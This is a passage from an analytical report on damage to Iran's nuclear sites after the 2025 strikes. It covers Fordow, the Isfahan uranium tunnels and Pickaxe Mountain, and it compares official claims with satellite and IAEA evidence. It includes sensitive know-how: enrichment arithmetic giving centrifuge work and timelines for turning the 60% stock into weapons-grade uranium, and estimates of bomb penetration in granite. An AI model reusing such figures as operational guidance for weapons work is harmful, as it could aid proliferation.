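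| By 26 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | None published | Certain | Fordow's critical infrastructure destroyed and the plant inoperable |
| By 26 June | Israel's military chief of staff | An unpublished assessment | Not stated | Programme set back by years |
| By 26 June | Iran's foreign ministry spokesman | Not described | Certain | Nuclear installations "badly damaged" |
| 26 June | Grossi | Power of the bombs, fragility of centrifuges | High | Fordow's centrifuges no longer operational |
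| 2 July | Pentagon spokesman | Internal intelligence assessments | Not stated | Programme set back by one to two years |
| 17 July | US officials, through NBC News | A later US assessment | Not stated | Fordow mostly destroyed; Natanz and Isfahan less badly damaged |
| September | IAEA | Satellite images | No formal grade | Fordow "suffered very significant damage" |
| 8 September | Institute for Science and International Security | Satellite images, IAEA reports | High | All centrifuges installed at the declared plants destroyed or inoperative |

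Trump made his claim within hours, before anyone could have collected much evidence about what had happened underground. In August the US government was still working on its final battle damage assessment.

Many of these people had reasons to describe the damage in a particular way. Trump and Hegseth wanted credit for a success. Israel had asked for the attack. Iran could minimise the damage to look strong or exaggerate it to discourage another attack, and its officials' description changed from "superficial" to "badly damaged" within days. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who opposed the attack, told CNN he suspected Republicans of leaking the DIA report to win support for more bombing, but admitted he had no way of knowing. These motives are a reason to look closely at the evidence behind each claim, and most of the speakers published no evidence.

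The later estimates should count for more than the DIA's first report because they were made with more time and information. They agree that Fordow suffered serious damage, but they agree much less than they seem to about what kind of damage it was.

### Whether the bombs broke into the halls

Caine's account is the best public evidence that the bombs damaged the halls. If eight or more MOPs travelled down two shafts and exploded at the bottom, it is hard to see how the halls could have escaped. He said the military knew from intelligence and from what its pilots saw that the bombs had exploded, but he published nothing showing how deep they were at the time.

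Crews in the following aircraft saw the first bombs go off, and one crew member described "the brightest explosion that I've ever seen". This confirms that the bombs exploded, but not that they reached the halls. Solid rock would have hidden an explosion deep inside it. The flash could have come up an open shaft from the halls, or from a bomb that exploded near the surface as it broke the concrete cap.

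Satellite images have the same limitation. On the day of the attack, the IAEA's Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that craters visible at Fordow indicated ground-penetrating bombs. As at Natanz, the craters could not show how deep the bombs went. At Fordow, they also could not show whether the bombs had followed the shafts. Caine warned that the MOP leaves no ordinary impact crater because it explodes deep underground, so there might be a great deal of damage beneath a small hole, or very little.

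The DIA's early judgment that most of the damage was above ground contradicts Caine's account more directly than its estimate of the delay does. If most of the energy had entered the halls, the main damage would have been underground. The DIA could easily have been wrong, since it had only a day's intelligence about a place nobody could see. But the government has not published the evidence for its different conclusion.

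At the briefing, Hegseth argued that the attack had succeeded, but he also said that anyone who wanted to know what was going on at Fordow should "go there and get a big shovel", because nobody was down there to assess it.

None of the Israeli statements that Hegseth read out claimed the bombs had entered the halls. The Israel Atomic Energy Commission said Fordow's critical infrastructure was destroyed and the plant could not operate. That would be true even if the bombs had wrecked only the ventilation and power equipment and left every centrifuge intact. This is a claim of functional defeat, which is more cautious than Trump's claim and much easier to support.

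### Whether the centrifuges still work

Fordow had nearly 2,800 centrifuges installed shortly before the war, if every cascade was full. Grossi thought few of them could have survived, but on 23 June he said that no one, including the IAEA, could assess the underground damage, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* reports. Three days later he told French media that "we already know" the machines were no longer active, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA chief*.

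No inspector had entered Fordow between the two statements, and Grossi acknowledged that satellite images could not show the full damage. He based his assessment on the power of the bombs and the fragility of centrifuges, which is good reasoning if the centrifuges were spinning at the time.

The case that the strike destroyed the centrifuges is weaker if they were not spinning, because stationary machines would have withstood the shock better, though blast entering the hall could still have wrecked them. Fordow had nine days' warning after Israel's first attacks, and operators who expected bombs could have shut the machines down safely. Iran's decision to cover the shafts with concrete would make more sense if it had already stopped the plant.

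Iran may also have removed some of the centrifuges before the American bombing, since Kamalvandi said that equipment had been moved offsite. Removing most of the 2,800 machines within a few days, in view of Israeli and American satellites, would have been a large job, so he may have meant spare parts or uranium, which is easier to carry. He made the statement after Israel had attacked but before the American bombing, when Iran also had a reason to claim that there was little left to hit.

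The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concludes that the attacks "destroyed or made inoperative" almost 22,000 centrifuges at Iran's declared plants. A destroyed centrifuge is scrap, but one that has only lost its power or its operators could run again after repairs. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) omits "made inoperative" from its headline. The difference hardly matters for judging whether Iran could enrich at Fordow in the months after the attack, but it matters a great deal for how long repairs would take and what Iran might salvage and install elsewhere.

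The public evidence strongly indicates that Fordow stopped enriching. The American, Israeli and Iranian governments all eventually described serious damage, and the DIA, in its sceptical report, also judged that the plant was out of action for the time being. Many centrifuges probably broke, since blast, ground shock and a sudden loss of power could each have broken them. The number is unknown, and nobody outside Iran has published a count based on anything seen inside the halls.

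### How long the attack delayed Iran

Estimates of the delay range from months to years, partly because they measure different things. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, while the DIA estimated how far the attack had set back the programme. Suppose Iran needed three years to rebuild Fordow but could install a few surviving or newly made cascades at another site in six months. Ratcliffe's estimate would then be right about Fordow and the DIA's about when Iran could enrich again, even if they agreed on the damage.

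The agencies did disagree, however, about the centrifuges. The DIA thought many were largely intact, while Gabbard called the facilities destroyed. Working centrifuges that Iran could reach would shorten the delay considerably. The uranium enriched to 60% matters even more, so any estimate of the delay depends heavily on whether it assumes Iran can still reach it.

The Pentagon based its figure of one to two years on unpublished assessments, so outsiders cannot tell what it assumed about hidden centrifuges, the uranium or Iran's willingness to rebuild.

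In October 2025, Grossi called the damage "severe" but said that Iran's technical knowledge had not vanished and that the country could rebuild its centrifuges, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also said that countries following the programme had reached the same conclusions as the IAEA. Those countries were probably relying on much the same satellite images, however.

By November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security judged that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges on a significant scale. The attacks had damaged centrifuge factories as well as enrichment plants, which makes replacing thousands of machines much slower. Iran had shown no visible recovery in five months, which is hard to reconcile with the shortest estimates of the delay if those meant that Iran would resume enrichment at its old sites. Iran could still have a small hidden plant that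 satellites missed.

Later events cannot easily settle the dispute over the damage. In February 2026 Trump claimed that Iran was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the United States cited the programme as one justification for going to war later that month. This shows that Washington did not regard the earlier attack as a lasting solution, but not that Fordow had recovered. The new war also made it impossible to see how quickly Iran would have rebuilt if left alone.

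### Fordow in late 2026

Iran began working on the surface at Fordow within days of the attack. An expert cited in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Iran Update* said that by 1 July 2025 Iran had reached the eastern tunnel entrance, cleared a path to the bombed areas and placed temporary covers over the ventilation shafts. Satellite images from 8 and 13 July showed more access roads and flattened ground. Iran had also covered the craters with soil, though it was unclear whether they were completely filled.

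The expert thought Iran was preparing for repairs or reconstruction underground. That reading is reasonable, but crews would do much of the same work to keep out rain, make the site safe or hide the holes from satellites. The images did not show whether anyone could get into the tunnel. Covering the craters also made it harder for outsiders to study the damage.

In a February 2026 report, just before the second war, the IAEA said it had seen activity at Fordow in commercial satellite images. It could not confirm the activity's purpose without access to the site, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In early July 2026, ynet's *העבודות באתר האיראני הסודי, והחשש* reported that new images showed almost no activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, while work continued at Pickaxe Mountain.

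By November there was work near Fordow again. Arab News' *Satellite images show major building work underway at Iranian military sites* reports that analysts at MAIAR, a British intelligence company, told the BBC that Iran was working on tunnel entrances near the enrichment complex. The BBC was investigating missile and other military sites, and Fordow lies on a Revolutionary Guard base, so the tunnels may have nothing to do with enrichment. Even if they lead to the plant, Iran could be reopening them to recover equipment, strengthening them against attack or blocking them.

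A running plant would probably show signs on the surface, such as regular traffic at the entrances, so long periods with little visible activity suggest that Fordow has not returned to normal operation. They are much weaker evidence of the condition of the equipment inside, because a hall of intact but idle centrifuges can look the same from above as a hall of scrap. Satellite images might also not reveal a single cascade of IR-6s, because it would need so little power and so few people.

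Inspectors could answer much of this in one visit, but Iran has not let them in. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. These dates come from a Persian version of the IAEA's latest report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

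By 13 November 2026, the date of that report, Iran had still given the IAEA no information about the state of any declared nuclear site except the Bushehr power plant. In the report, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" and suggested "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that there was "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, Murphy reports. If they are right about Fordow, people can now safely reach at least part of the plant, which would be useful evidence about the entrances but would not show that the halls are intact.

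Inspectors would have a good record to work from, because IAEA staff were inside Fordow on 10 June 2025, twelve days before the American attack. They could compare the halls with what staff saw then, look for breaches where the shafts come in, and count the missing, broken and intact centrifuges. But the evidence gets harder to interpret with every month of delay, because Iran can remove machines, clear debris and repair walls. After a year and a half, an empty hall could mean that the bombs destroyed the centrifuges or that Iran took them away.

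## The Isfahan tunnels and the enriched uranium

The United States attacked Isfahan with cruise missiles on 22 June 2025 and did not try to get through the rock above the tunnels. It dropped MOPs only on the other two sites, Fordow and Natanz. Yet the Isfahan tunnels held much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which matters more for building a bomb than any hall of centrifuges. The missiles damaged the tunnel entrances. Iran has since dug its way back in, fortified one entrance and then buried all three entrances under soil.

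### The surface plants and the tunnels

The surface buildings at Isfahan were used for the chemical processing before and after enrichment. One plant produced the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges enrich, and others made reactor fuel or could turn enriched uranium into metal. Israel bombed four of these facilities on 13 June and, a week later, bombed buildings that it linked to centrifuge manufacturing. General Caine said the American Tomahawks were aimed at "key surface infrastructure targets", according to CSIS.

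The tunnels run under a mountain just north of these buildings. Iran built them in about 2005 and told the IAEA that it would move sensitive materials and equipment there if it came under attack. The tunnels have three known entrances, which the Institute for Science and International Security calls northern, middle and southern.

Caine reportedly told lawmakers after the strike that the military had used no MOPs on the tunnels because the tunnels were too deep for the bomb to work. Before that remark became public, CSIS had suggested that Isfahan might have stronger air defences or that the targets there did not need a deep-penetrating bomb. The number of bombs may also have mattered, since the seven B-2s could carry only fourteen MOPs and dropped all of them on Fordow and Natanz.

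A uranium store is also harder to disable than an enrichment plant. A plant needs electricity and cooling for its centrifuges and fresh air for its operators. Uranium in steel containers needs none of these, so an attacker outside can only block access to it.

Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage the missiles did inside the tunnels. The Institute thinks it could be severe if the Tomahawks carried newer warheads with more penetrating power, but the Pentagon did not answer its questions about the warheads. Reuters reported in ThePrint that the complex appears to have escaped destruction. That seems more likely, because Iran had filled the entrances with soil before the American attack, and the soil would have absorbed much of the blast.

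The damage on the surface is much clearer, and it affects future production more than the existing stock. Without its conversion plant, Iran cannot make much new feed for centrifuges. But the 60% uranium is already hexafluoride, so Iran could enrich it further without that plant. It would need a chemical facility only later, to turn the gas into metal for a weapon.

### What closing a portal achieves

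A bomb or missile that collapses a tunnel entrance blocks access to what is stored deeper inside but does not damage it. The owner must bring in excavators, clear the debris and perhaps shore up the entrance before removing anything. Retrieval also becomes easier to detect, since satellites can see excavators and fresh soil.

Satellite images show how long this lasted at Isfahan:

| Date | Northern entrance | Middle entrance | Southern entrance |
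|---|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Iran probably gets in | Full of soil | Full of soil |
| Late July 2025 | Vehicles come and go again | Full of soil | Full of soil |
| October–November 2025 | Rebuilt; open on 20 November | Iran clears the soil; no image shows the door open | Full of soil |
| 24–29 January 2026 | Open, with vehicles nearby | Iran buries it again | Iran adds more soil |
| 8–10 February 2026 | Buried | Buried | Buried |

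Iran therefore probably had access to the tunnels through one entrance within about a week of the attack. It then closed that entrance for several weeks to rebuild it. By November it had also put up two thick barriers in front of the entrance, apparently to stop a missile from flying straight at the door. Vehicles had to curve around them.

Iran itself carried out the later burials. In *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) describe lines of dump trucks carrying soil towards the entrances in late January and interpret this as Iran preparing to be attacked again. By 9 February no vehicles were visible around the entrances, according to Iran International's *All entrances to Esfahan nuclear tunnel complex now completely buried*. The Jerusalem Post reported the Institute's explanation that the soil would weaken an air strike and hinder a special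 forces raid to seize or destroy the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

An attacker and a defender can thus both want a tunnel entrance blocked, at different times. Soil in the entrance protects the contents, but it also keeps the owner out until somebody removes it. Iran could accept that because uranium can sit untouched for years, but it could not have kept a working enrichment plant blocked for long.

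Closing the portals delayed Iran by days or weeks at the entrance it most wanted to reopen. As at Fordow, only repeated attacks could have made the delay last. No published account describes an attack on the crews at Isfahan before the second war. Closing portals also works only on entrances the attacker knows about.

### How much uranium there is, and its bulk

The figure of 440.9 kg is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025. The IAEA says its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and it estimated the rest from information Iran had provided and the plants' past output. Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20%, just over 6 tonnes enriched to up to 5%, and 2.4 tonnes enriched to up to 2%, all as hexafluoride.

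The 60% stock weighs only about 650 kg, including the fluorine, and as a solid it would take up some 130 litres, less than a bathtub. Operators have to divide it among small containers and keep them apart so that no chain reaction can start. A standard American cylinder for highly enriched uranium holds about 25 kg of hexafluoride, so 27 of them would hold the whole stock and weigh less than two tonnes when filled. Iran's containers may be different, but a few trucks could carry them all. Iran has only one such stock, which it cannot copy the way it could copy the weights of an AI model.

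### Where the uranium may be

In a confidential report to member states in February 2026, the IAEA first said where Iran had kept the 60% enriched uranium, according to The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says* (2026). The report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), became public in March. It states that the Isfahan tunnels stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60% for four facilities in the complex, but does not give the amount. Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was there, according to Reuters. The rest was presumably at Fordow and Natanz.

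On 22 June 2025, just after the American strike, Israeli officials told the *New York Times* that Iran might have moved uranium out of Fordow. CSIS was sceptical. Images from 19 June showed 16 dump trucks outside the tunnels, and the six entrances were sealed with rock and sand before the attack, which looked like defensive work rather than removal. The Institute for Science and International Security suspected that Iran had moved uranium or equipment into tunnels near Natanz before 22 June, and pointed to a truck leaving that area on 18 June. The image does not show what the truck carried, so it is weak evidence.

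Iran may also have moved material into Isfahan. In January 2026, Albright and colleagues thought this was more plausible than Iran moving material out, because vehicles were still at the northern entrance while crews buried the other two entrances. On 6 February, the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked to check the uranium inside. Some of the vehicles may have been carrying only soil.

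There is good reason to think most of the uranium stayed where it was. If the tunnels were too deep for a MOP, they were safer than a truck on an open road under Israeli aircraft. But the stock is small enough that Iran could have moved it between satellite passes, so the lack of images showing a transfer does not rule one out.

The IAEA's statements have become more guarded. In November 2025 it still assessed that the stocks had not left their sites, although Iran might have moved them within those sites. In July 2026 Grossi said he believed they were still at Iran's nuclear facilities, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). On 18 November he said the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي: لا نعرف أين مواد إيران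 النووية* (2026). Grossi's two statements are compatible, because in July he gave his belief and in November he described what the agency could confirm.

### From the stock to a number of bombs

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. Iran's stock of 440.9 kg at 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. This is the source of the usual figure of ten bombs, which Grossi gave in an interview cited in Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). He added that the figure did not mean Iran had a nuclear weapon. CSIS's figure of nine came from an earlier stock of about 400 kg.

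The actual number of bombs depends on how much uranium-235 Iran loses in the last enrichment step and how much each weapon needs. If operators leave 20% uranium-235 in the waste, as in Goldston's calculation, the stock yields about 252 kg of 90% uranium, enough for nine bombs by the IAEA's standard. If a bomb needs only 15–20 kg of weapons-grade uranium, as Albright and colleagues assume, the same amount is enough for 12 to 16.

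The time needed depends mainly on which centrifuges Iran could still use. Goldston's figures give about 62 separative work units (SWU) for each bomb by the IAEA's yardstick and 564 SWU for the whole stock:

| Working centrifuges | First bomb's worth of 90% uranium | Whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| One cascade of 174 IR-1s | about 7½ months | nearly 6 years |
| One cascade of 175 IR-6s | 25 days | 7–8 months |
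| Three IR-6 cascades | about 8 days | 2½ months |
| Five IR-6 cascades | 5 days | 6–7 weeks |

These times are close to the minimum because they assume that the cascades suit the task and work at full capacity from the first day. They also leave out reaching the uranium, setting up the machines and building a warhead, which could easily take longer. Iran would still need few machines, since three IR-6 cascades have only 525, about 2% of the number it had installed before the war.

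Iran's 5% uranium is much less useful for a quick bomb than its 60% stock. If all six tonnes were at 5%, they would contain about 300 kg of uranium-235, more than the 60% stock does. But enriching them to 90% would take about 12,500 SWU, or nearly 14 years in one IR-6 cascade, compared with about 1,200 SWU for the 60% stock. Both SWU figures assume that operators strip the waste to the uranium-235 concentration of natural uranium.

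### The enrichment plant declared on 12 June 2025

Iran may have planned to use the tunnels for enriching uranium as well as storing it. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, Iran told the IAEA about a new facility, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. The IAEA's board had voted the same day to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran agreed to an immediate inspection, and the agency planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing began.

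No inspector has seen the plant since. According to Dawn, Grossi said in March 2026 that it was underground, but that he did not know whether it was "simply an empty hall", had concrete pads ready for centrifuges, or already had some machines installed. An empty hall would need months of work, while a few finished IR-6 cascades could enrich the 60% uranium without it leaving the mountain.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location, its status under safeguards or whether it contained nuclear material. It was "increasingly concerned" that Iran would not let it inspect the plant or examine the design. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, and the Institute had reached the same conclusion. Iran has told the agency only that both the plant and the tunnel complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks",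 without saying whether they are in the same place.

Iran had declared that the plant existed but had not provided its design. The dispute repeats the one over Fordow, because in February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the revised Code 3.1, which requires countries to declare new plants early. CSIS reports that Iran said the new plant would start soon. If it was about to start, the notice may have been late even under the original six-month deadline.

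In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the plant's design at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter a bombed tunnel. Iran still refused, perhaps because it feared that telling the agency the exact location would also reveal it to the United States and Israel. That would be a serious concern for any government under attack, but a government hiding a working plant could also use it as an excuse.

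If the plant was in these tunnels, it was probably not enriching uranium in February 2026, because soil covered all the known entrances. But Iran seems to have valued other enrichment equipment at Isfahan. During the winter it put a new roof on a bombed surface building where Albright and colleagues think it had made centrifuge parts. They suggest Iran wanted either to save the structure or to recover equipment out of sight. In October 2026 Grossi still saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

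### Eighteen months without checks on the stock

The IAEA keeps track of uranium by weighing and sampling it, sealing containers, filming storage areas and returning regularly. This gives inspectors "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from one check to the next. If the record breaks, they have to find and measure the material again. Grossi told the board in June 2026 that the agency had lost this continuity for the material at the bombed sites (IAEA, 2026).

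The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a country diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. It told Iran at the end of July 2025 that a check was already overdue. By November 2026 about 18 months had passed, at least twice as long as a single IR-6 cascade would need to enrich the whole stock to weapons grade.

Iran let inspectors return to the Bushehr power plant in August 2025, and by late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged declared facility except an unfinished power plant. The second war stopped these visits, and inspections then resumed only at Bushehr. Inspectors were there on 12–15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). In early November, an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman said they had been there again a few days before, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

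Iran says normal inspections are impossible while it faces attack. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said in November that inspectors could not enter the sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He also said the IAEA probably wanted to assess how well American weapons had worked. This worry is reasonable at Fordow, where inspectors could settle much of the dispute over the MOPs, but less convincing at Isfahan, where the United States used none and inspectors mainly want to count containers.

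The IAEA says Iran cannot legally make its safeguards duties depend on the end of a threat. In September 2026 its board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China against, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). The agency reported in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency was describing missing evidence and has not claimed that any diversion took place.

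### Seizing, removing or diluting the uranium

Soldiers could in principle capture the uranium, and the stock is light enough for one large helicopter to carry. But to reach it, they would need to hold the ground around the tunnels, deep inside Iran, while heavy machines dug out an entrance. Iranian crews needed several days to do this in June 2025, when they were not under fire. The soldiers would then have to find the containers and check that none was missing, in tunnels that Iran has had years to prepare for defence.

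Blowing up the containers inside would be quicker, but the uranium would still be there. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture to form poisonous compounds, which would contaminate the tunnels. Iran might later recover some of the uranium from the debris, and outsiders could not easily tell how much.

An agreement would make recovering the uranium far easier. Giving up or diluting the 60% enriched uranium was Iran's main concession in the June 2026 negotiations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*. The newspaper expected the recovery to take weeks or months and to require special machines and protective suits. Digging might be the easier part at Isfahan, since Iran had already reopened the northern entrance once. Inspectors would still have to measure every container and explain any shortfall from the 440.9 kg. A shortfall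 could mean that some uranium had leaked, that the estimate was slightly wrong or that Iran had hidden part of the stock.

Shipping the uranium abroad would put it out of Iran's reach, while diluting it would leave it in Iran but undo most of the enrichment. Iran would have to mix the whole stock with about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium to bring it down to 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal. Getting back to 60% would then take about 14,000 SWU, or more than 15 years for one IR-6 cascade. But the mixing requires working equipment for handling uranium hexafluoride, and the attacks wrecked much of Iran's.

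None of this had happened when the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In November Grossi said that Qatar and others were still trying to arrange a political agreement, without the IAEA's involvement. He wanted inspections to resume step by step without waiting for a deal, but Iran refused. Meanwhile, the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

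## Pickaxe Mountain: a deeper site built after Fordow

Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex about 2 kilometres south of Natanz, is the newest of the four sites and probably the deepest. It lies under a peak that Iranians call Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La. Iran began building it in late 2020, nine years after the US Air Force received its first MOPs, so the designers knew which bomb they had to keep out. The United States has since ordered a successor to the MOP and prepared new tests in granite. The site is therefore a good test of whether a defender can dig faster than an attacker can improve its bombs.

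### From a centrifuge workshop to a suspected enrichment plant

After an explosion wrecked the centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in July 2020, Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear programme, announced that work had begun on an underground replacement. Iran has described Pickaxe as a centrifuge factory since 2021, but Western intelligence agencies suspect it is also building an undeclared enrichment plant there, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) adds that Iran may want to move weapons-related work there, such as the uranium conversion and metal-making it lost at Isfahan.

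La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) reports that Iran says no nuclear activity takes place at the site. That could be true even if the site held a working centrifuge factory, since centrifuges can be assembled without uranium. A buried factory would still matter a great deal, because the 2025 attacks slowed Iran's recovery partly by wrecking its centrifuge workshops. In September 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images could not show what was happening at Pickaxe and that IAEA inspectors should check on the ground, but Iran has not let them in.

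The same mountain range holds an older tunnel complex, built in 2007, which news reports sometimes confuse with the new one. It was inactive for more than a decade. In August 2025 Iran was reinforcing its entrances with thick concrete slabs and burying them in soil, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The truck that made the Institute suspect a uranium transfer just before the American attack had come from this older complex. By September 2025 Iran had completed a single wall around both complexes.

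### Depth and granite

Published depths for the new complex range from 80 to 137 metres, and none of the sources names who made the estimates. CSIS cites open-source estimates of 80 to 100 metres. The Media Line's *Israeli Intelligence Says Iran Hid Centrifuges at Mountain Site* gives 90 to 137 metres of solid rock, and FDD says only that the site is deeper than Fordow. If Fordow's halls are 80 to 90 metres down, the lowest of these figures would make Pickaxe no deeper than Fordow.

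CSIS doubts the depth estimates it cites because they rely on the volume of the spoil heaps outside. Digging a tunnel six metres high, six wide and 500 long produces 18,000 cubic metres of rock whether the tunnel is level or slopes down. But if it drops one metre in every ten, it ends 50 metres lower than a level one. Analysts can therefore use the heaps to estimate roughly how much space Iran has dug, but not how much rock lies above it.

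The type of rock matters as well as its thickness. The MOP is advertised as penetrating 60 metres of concrete, but CSIS describes the mountain as granite, which is commonly three to six times as strong as that concrete. By Young's penetration equation, the bomb would travel roughly 30 to 40% less far in granite, or about 40 metres. NPR's calculation for medium-strength rock gives 7.9 metres. By either figure, a single MOP would stop far above a hall 80 metres down.

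Real granite also has cracks. The Institute saw water flowing steadily from the main eastern portal, the only one of the four that Iran had not yet stabilised, and suggested that crews had met unexpected geology. Sound granite lets almost no water through, so the water probably follows fractures. Fractures might let a bomb go deeper or push it off course, and outsiders can't tell which without cores drilled from the mountain. Describing the rock only as "granite" therefore makes its protection sound better understood than it is.

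### Six years of satellite images

CSIS published its study on 9 September 2026. Its main source was a radar satellite, which sends out pulses and records how strongly the ground reflects them. Flat desert looks dark, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright. Radar works at night and through cloud, so CSIS could follow the site continuously from 2020. CSIS compared the radar record with optical images that show where crews had exposed bare soil, then checked its findings against much sharper pictures taken on 9 July and 9 August 2026.

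The combined record shows three phases of construction. Iran built heavily until April 2024, and the amount of bare soil changed a lot, probably because crews were cutting roads. The site was then quieter until January 2026, apart from some work in late 2025. Since January 2026 all the roads have been busy at once, and CSIS found more activity on them than at any earlier time.

During the latest phase, the radar reflections grew stronger while the area of bare soil shrank. CSIS takes this to mean vehicles and hard surfaces on ground that crews had already cleared, rather than new excavation. The sharper pictures support that reading, showing that Iran has laid fresh concrete on the roads and around the portals and has flattened or removed spoil heaps. CSIS concludes that Iran has probably moved from digging the tunnels to building inside them. Removing the heaps also makes them harder to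 measure.

Analysts disagreed about whether work sped up after the June 2025 strikes. CSIS reported in October 2025 that it had, while the Institute saw no expansion or acceleration, only the late stages of a project that was already well advanced. The longer radar record fits the Institute's account better because it shows that most of that summer and autumn fell in the quiet phase.

Since the bombing of Fordow, much of Iran's visible work at Pickaxe Mountain has been on the entrances. Between June and September 2025 it extended and reinforced several of them and fitted doors. From 10 February 2026, less than three weeks before the second war, it began hardening two entrances using dump trucks and cement mixers, according to L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions*. The entrances bend in a U shape, so a missile cannot fly straight down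 the tunnel. The walls at the bend also weaken a blast from outside by reflecting part of it back, but a bomb can still collapse the entrance itself.

CSIS thinks the site is probably not yet able to enrich uranium. Construction has not paused, security inside the perimeter has not tightened, and the satellite images show only construction vehicles and equipment. These are good reasons to doubt that a large plant is running. They are weaker evidence against a single cascade, which satellites could miss, and almost no evidence against equipment being stored there.

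### The Israeli claim about centrifuges

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 20 July 2026 that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe the previous autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Israel also believes that part of Iran's enriched uranium is there, according to Yeung's CNN article *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* (2026). If both claims were true, Iran would have the two main things it needs to make weapons-grade uranium inside one mountain.

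CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the claim about centrifuges, because its images show how much traffic used the roads but not what the trucks carried. The alleged transfer falls mostly within the site's quiet phase, but it would not have needed much traffic. If each truck carried, say, 50 centrifuges, moving 2,000 would take 40 trips, which would be easy to miss on a construction site.

It is less clear where thousands of machines could have come from, since the Institute judged that the 2025 attacks had left Iran with no working centrifuges at its declared plants and little ability to make more. But some of the idle machines at Natanz may have survived, and nobody blocked the vehicle ramp there until March 2026. Iran may also have had centrifuges that the IAEA never counted. In its analysis of images from September 2025, the Institute considered whether Iran would gather its surviving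 equipment at Pickaxe, but thought that digging out and moving such valuable equipment would expose it to attack.

The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Israel has published no evidence for it, and the claim became public just as the United States was considering whether to attack the site. Donald Trump said the same month that Washington saw "no activity" there, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Trump vows to strike Natanz nuclear facility once again*. His statement contradicts Israel's claim only if "activity" included storing centrifuges as well as enriching uranium. Iran could have centrifuges stored at Pickaxe and still be months from running them.

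### Tests in granite and a new bomb

DTRA, the Pentagon agency that helped develop the MOP, has been preparing underground tests at the White Sands range. TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* describes two construction jobs at a White Sands site used for tests in hard rock. On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war began, DTRA announced that it had hired a local builder without competitive bidding. It said the work was urgent because it had to prepare for "a live-fire test designed to validate classified capabilities against rapidly emerging threats".

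The other job is to repair Tunnel 7, which earlier "incidents" damaged. The tunnel is about six metres high and wide. The builder must restore it, help install instruments for the tests and make it safe to enter afterwards. The government planned to invite bids from about 21 January to 20 February 2026, according to a notice copied by SAM Daily (2026). All tunnel construction must be finished by 15 June 2027, so the repair may still be under way.

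Unnamed sources told CNN that the planned live-fire test was connected to the Iran war and the need to attack Iran's deepest sites. CNN could not confirm that the test had taken place, TWZ reports. Satellite images showed work at White Sands between mid-February and mid-March, but it could have been for another project. The contracts show that DTRA was spending money on the problem in a hurry, but not that it has found a solution.

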